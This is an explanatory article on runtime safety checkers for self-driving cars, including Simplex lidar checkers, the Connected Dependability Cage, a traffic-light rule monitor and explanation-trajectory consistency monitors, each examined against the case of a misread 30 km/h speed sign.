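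A misread speed sign might not appear among the errors. If the engineers define danger as an imminent collision, a plan to drive at 80 km/h through an empty street with a 30 km/h limit counts as correctly allowed. To record it as an error, they would have to include speeding in the definition and know the real limit on every street in the log.

### Perception Simplex: a lidar check for obstacles

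Perception Simplex applies Sha's idea to a network that can overlook an obstacle. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the checker uses lidar and a conventional algorithm that groups nearby laser points into objects. It doesn't classify the objects, since knowing that something is there is enough for braking.

Because the method is geometric, engineers can work out in advance what it will find. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

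*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings of the algorithm. A tall obstacle meets the condition from far away and a low one only from nearby. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time.

The table uses invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 metres, with the same braking assumptions as before.

| Height of obstacle | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest speed with a guaranteed stop |
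|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 20 m | 40 km/h |
| 1.1 m | 50 m | 73 km/h |
| 1.7 m | 80 m | 98 km/h |

If the network misses an obstacle that matters, the checker overrides it and brings the car to a full stop. This guarantee holds whatever caused the miss, including an attack on the network, because the checker doesn't use the network's result.

The design also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. Bansal and colleagues consider this realistic for motorways with separate carriageways, but they leave crossing traffic as an open problem. The checker has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

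### Synergistic Simplex: letting the checker use the network

Synergistic Simplex reduces these unnecessary stops by letting the network and the checker exchange information. Safety engineers normally forbid a checker to rely on the output of a network they cannot verify, so the paper's main contribution is a set of conditions under which the checker may do so.

In the direction from checker to network, the procedure has three steps:

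1. The network proposes an action. If it satisfies the safety constraints, the car carries it out.
2. If it doesn't, the checker sends the constraints to the network, for example the position of a missed obstacle, and requests a new proposal.
3. If the new proposal also violates the constraints, the checker carries out its own safe action.

Bansal and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the chosen action always satisfies the constraints. The checker must never approve an action that violates the constraints. A safe action must always exist, and taking it must leave the car in a state where another safe action is possible. And the checker must operate within the limits for which engineers verified it, such as the maximum speed.

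The opposite direction, from network to checker, is riskier because an error could spread to the checker. The researchers draw the driving software as a graph in which an arrow runs from one function to another if the second depends on the first. The graph must have no loops, and all paths must end at a single function, such as the planner. A function's position relative to the obstacle detector determines whether the checker may use that function.

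| Position of the function | Example | May the checker use its output? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: no path connects it to the obstacle detector | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: the obstacle detector depends on it | Preparation of the sensor data | No |
| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | Planning | No, because this would create a loop |

An upstream function is unsuitable because a single error there could cause errors in both the network and the checker. With an independent function, the original guarantee still holds. If the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector is correct, the failure has zero probability of affecting the car's plan.

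The guarantee does not apply when both detectors fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to a wrong plan, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle error, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the checker. When both are wrong, the probability of a wrong plan is

network alone: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂

Perception Simplex: *f*₁

Synergistic Simplex: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

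If all three values are 0.5, the results are 75%, 50% and 62.5%. Bansal and colleagues argue that the new link introduces no new failure modes, because neither version offers a guarantee when lane detection fails. But by their own formula, the car is worse off than with Perception Simplex. If a wrong lane boundary places an obstacle in the next lane, a checker that brakes for everything in view would still stop, but the new checker might not.

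Such double failures may also be more common than one would expect of functions called "independent". The definition requires only that no path connects the two functions, so they may still share a camera or an earlier processing step. Low sun could then make both fail at once, just as dirt on a sign can cause several sign readers to misread it.

### What the tests measured

The researchers tested the link from network to checker in CARLA, a driving simulator, running each system ten times in each scene. To create the network's error artificially, they recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The checker brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

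| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both checkers prevented every collision, and lane information raised the share of completed routes from 10% to 70%. The remaining 30% of runs still ended with an unnecessary stop, and the completed runs took almost 50% longer than with the network alone. With either checker, the car never reached its destination when the obstacle was in its own lane, partly because the researchers ended each run once the car stopped.

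They tested the link from the checker to the network separately, in the nuPlan simulator, because the network in CARLA could not accept constraints. When an obstacle in its own lane was missed, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%). The planner had sometimes begun changing lanes early enough for the checker's information to be useful.

These were small tests under favourable conditions, with no other traffic, clear weather and stationary obstacles. The researchers also assumed correct lane detection, so the results don't show how much less safe the car is when that assumption fails.

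### Can a lidar checker make a misread sign harmless?

Neither version of the checker reads signs. If the network misreads a 30 sign as 80 and the road ahead is clear, accelerating violates no constraint, so the checker allows it just as it would after a real 80 sign. A possible defence is that the misreading doesn't matter much, because the checker will still stop the car before it hits anything.

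That defence works for some obstacles but not others. With the invented values above, an adult standing in the road is detectable from 80 metres, and a car travelling at 80 km/h needs 58 metres to stop. A child 1.1 metres tall is guaranteed to be detectable only from 50 metres, so the car could hit the child at about 37 km/h. At the legal speed of 30 km/h, the car would need only 13 metres to stop.

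Lidar also cannot detect a child hidden behind a parked car. If the child steps out 20 metres ahead, a car doing 30 km/h can stop in time. At 80 km/h, the car travels 22 metres during the one-second reaction time, so it reaches the child before braking. A faster checker would help, but the lidar in the CARLA tests supplied only two measurements per second, and a car doing 80 km/h travels 11 metres between them. Low speed limits exist largely because of such situations, so a checker that ignores the limit loses the limit's protection.

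A designer could cap the car's speed at the highest speed for which the guarantee holds, which is 73 km/h in the case of the child. This would limit the damage from reading 30 as 80, but the car would still travel at more than twice the speed limit. The opposite misreading, 80 as 30, makes the car brake sharply on a fast road. The checker looks for obstacles ahead, so it does not account for the vehicle behind.

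If "do not exceed the legal limit" were added to the constraints, the checker would need a source for the limit. The conditions of Bansal and colleagues would allow it to use the network's reading, because a sign reader does not depend on obstacle detection. The proof would then cover missed obstacles only when the reading is right. If the network misread the sign as 80, the checker would enforce a limit of 80.

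To catch the misreading, engineers would have to make the checker protect the sign classifier itself. The checker may not then use the rectangle drawn by the network's sign detector, which is upstream of the classifier, so it has to find the sign on its own. It also needs a simpler, verifiable way to read the number. In the GTSRB competition, the simpler statistical method misread about 546 of the 12,630 test images, compared with 68 for the best committee of networks. As a checker for the committee, it would have rejected at least 478 correct readings, or 3.8%. It also has no guarantee like the lidar one, which depends on an object's size and distance, not on what is printed on it.

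### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam, Habib and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have built a broader safety architecture that also compares what objects are (*Connected Dependability Cage*, 2026). It adds two monitors and several levels of fallback to the car's perception system.

The function monitor compares the results of several networks that use different sensors. Comparing every object would cause too many alarms, because a lidar may detect things outside the camera's view. The monitor therefore checks only objects within a safe zone around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. A majority of the networks must confirm each object in this zone. The monitor compares the object's class, distance and dimensions, and raises an alarm if the differences exceed limits derived from a hazard analysis.

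The anomaly monitor checks the camera image for anything that did not occur in training, using methods related to those of the reconstruction monitor for snowy and foggy signs. It covers unusual objects and unusual behaviour, such as a cyclist riding on the back wheel.

| Situation | Planned response |
|---|---|
| One network contradicts the others | A voter leaves out that network's results |
| The scene contains something unfamiliar | The car switches to a rule-based method that uses only lidar |
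| Continuing would be too dangerous | The car comes to a controlled or emergency stop |
| The car cannot resolve the problem | A remote operator changes the driving mode, stops the car or steers it |

The rule-based method groups laser points and classifies the groups by shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. It is less capable than the networks but does not depend on training data. When either monitor raises an alarm, the car also records the sensor data so that developers can use the scene for further training.

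### From a model car to a Volkswagen

The function monitor was first tested on a 1:8 scale model car. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) fitted the car with a stereo camera and a lidar camera and ran the same type of object-detection network on the images from each. The car stood still on a laboratory track in all three tests.

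| Object | Position | Detected by | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden figure of a person | Outside the safe zone | Lidar camera only | Consistent |
| Wooden figure of a person | Inside the safe zone | Lidar camera only | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light | Inside the safe zone | Both | Consistent |

The monitor gave the expected result each time, but in the traffic light test it compared only the object's class, distance, width and height, not the colour of the light. If one network had reported red and the other green, the monitor would still have classified them as consistent. The same problem arises with a speed limit sign if both networks report only "traffic sign".

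The 2026 tests used a full-size Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, Aslam and colleagues put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar network did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the contradiction and triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks, the monitor could not have told which one to leave out.

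In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and triggered an emergency stop. The researchers then trained the perception network on the recorded scene and repeated the test. The network recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that the network learned this case, but because the second test used the same kind of scene, it does not show whether the network would recognise people in other unusual positions.

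Both tests were demonstrations, without error rates or counts of false alarms. The researchers tested the monitors separately and did not test the switch to the rule-based lidar method. That switch matters because, in a moving car, the fallback has to take over with an accurate picture of the surroundings before the car reaches the next obstacle.

A 30 sign misread as 80 could pass both monitors. The sign stands beside the road, so it may lie outside the safe zone, where the function monitor ignores it. Inside the zone, the camera and lidar data can match on the sign's position and size without any comparison of the number. Developers could include the number and add a second camera network to read it, but this would be redundant sign reading, in which both networks can make the same mistake.

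The anomaly monitor would react only if the sign looked unfamiliar. Even then, the car would switch to the rule-based lidar method, which cannot read signs, so the car would still need another source for the speed limit.

If neither monitor reacts, the car accelerates and the safe zone grows, because a faster car needs more room to brake. The architecture thus adapts to the higher speed without detecting the misreading that caused it.

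### Where a traffic-light monitor gets the colour

The monitors described so far check for obstacles and inconsistencies. Others check whether the car obeys a traffic rule, which seems closer to what a speed limit requires. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) presents one for the moment when a light changes from green to amber.

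The monitor uses two distances from the stop line. *X*_C is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and *X*₀ is the greatest distance from which it can still clear the junction before the amber phase ends. If *X*_C is larger than *X*₀, a car between the two is in what engineers call the dilemma zone, where it can neither stop comfortably nor get through in time.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, the amber phase lasts three seconds, and the far side of the junction is 20 metres past the stop line. The car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so *X*₀ is about 22 metres. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², *X*_C is about 25 metres. If the car is between these two distances from the line, the monitor triggers emergency braking at 7 m/s², which stops the car in about 15 metres, before the line. If the car is closer than 22 metres, the monitor lets it drive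 on.

The researchers wrote these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The rule for a red or amber light is, in simplified form,

always: if (red or amber) and distance = *X*_C, then brake in the next step

This rule is precise, and a program can check it quickly. But the monitor gets the colour from YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects in camera images. If the network mistakes red for green, the "if" part is false and the rule requires nothing. The car can then drive through a red light without the monitor registering a violation. Aniculaesei and Elhajji acknowledge that their system assumes reliable detection of the change from green to amber, and leave missed or wrong detections to future work.

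A speed limit monitor would have the same weakness, because a car that misreads a 30 sign as 80 still obeys a limit of 80.

The system performed well in tests under that assumption. In 100 simulated approaches to a red light, with target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car committed no violations, and the monitor typically reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds. In 27 further runs, one for each distance tested, the system found the relevant light at every distance up to 76 metres. But when the car was close, it also treated lights for other lanes or directions as relevant, making one or two of these mistakes at 20 to 25 metres and three or four below 10 metres. A speed monitor would have similar difficulty with signs for an exit lane.

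The simulations used straight roads without rain or fog. A manually controlled vehicle replaced the automated one, so the study could not measure how often the monitor and an automated driving system would both misread the same light. If both used the same detector, they would misread the same lights.

A monitor might be able to check the colour of a traffic light without relying on the camera. Aniculaesei and Elhajji mention earlier work in which cars receive the phase and timing of the lights directly by radio. A printed speed sign transmits nothing, and the nearest equivalent is the speed limit on a map, which may be outdated.

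### Driving models that explain their plans

Some newer systems replace separate perception and planning steps with one large model. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and produces a written explanation, such as "slow down because the light is red", and a trajectory for the next few seconds. A monitor can raise an alarm when the trajectory does not match the explanation.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model from Nvidia. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories in simulations reconstructed from real drives. Human annotators first judged whether each explanation was reliable, meaning it matched the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense.

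Fifty of the explanations, a third of the total, failed. Of these, 43 contained a claim that the scene did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Seven contained an unsafe proposal and six were illogical; some had two of these faults. The researchers had chosen the scenes for variety, so the one-third figure is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary driving.

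They then tested the consistency monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable explanations. The simplest monitor translates the explanation and the trajectory into fixed labels, such as "turn left", and compares them. The others ask an AI model whether the two match, giving it either the planned positions and speeds alone or lane data as well. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic that was the most accurate judge when given lane data. It also includes, for comparison, a monitor that ignores the explanation and raises an alarm if another road user is within about two seconds' reach.

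| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms on matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | Alarms on safe trajectories (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Positions and speeds | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Positions, speeds and lane data | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Two-second distance | – | – | 4 | 33 |

Lane data helped because a car that follows a bend can seem to be turning. In one case, the explanation was "nudge left" to avoid a bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original direction because the road bent to the right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, which matched the explanation.

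Even the best monitor was a poor safety alarm on its own, since only seven of its 25 alarms concerned unsafe trajectories. Many mismatches were harmless, and some unsafe plans matched their explanations. The human labels show how many dangerous cases no consistency monitor could catch. They include 15 more unsafe trajectories that the researchers picked from runs on 117 hazardous or unusual scenes.

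| | Does not match explanation | Matches explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trajectories, main set | 19 | 72 |
| Unsafe trajectories, main set | 7 | 2 |
| Unsafe trajectories, hazardous scenes | 10 | 5 |

A perfect consistency monitor would miss two of the nine unsafe trajectories in the main set and five of the 15 in the hazardous set. These counts are small and depend partly on human judgement. For the hazardous set, a second annotator initially agreed with only 13 of 19 labels for whether the explanation was reliable, and the researchers settled the disagreements afterwards.

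None of these seven cases involves a misread sign, because annotators judged that all seven explanations matched the scene. An explanation based on a misread sign would be unreliable, and the researchers excluded unreliable explanations when they tested the monitors. Eight more unsafe trajectories in the main collection had unreliable explanations. The proportions above therefore don't show how a consistency monitor would perform on misread signs.

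Suppose the model misreads a 30 km/h sign and gives the explanation "accelerate because the speed limit is 80". Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, enough time for the car to go from 30 to about 65 km/h at a gentle 1.5 m/s². This trajectory matches the explanation, so a consistency monitor that compares the two should accept it. If the trajectory instead stayed at 30, the monitor should raise an alarm, even though the car would be driving at the legal speed.

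A monitor could catch the error by checking the explanation against the scene, as the annotators did by watching the video. To check "the speed limit is 80" automatically, it would have to read the sign.
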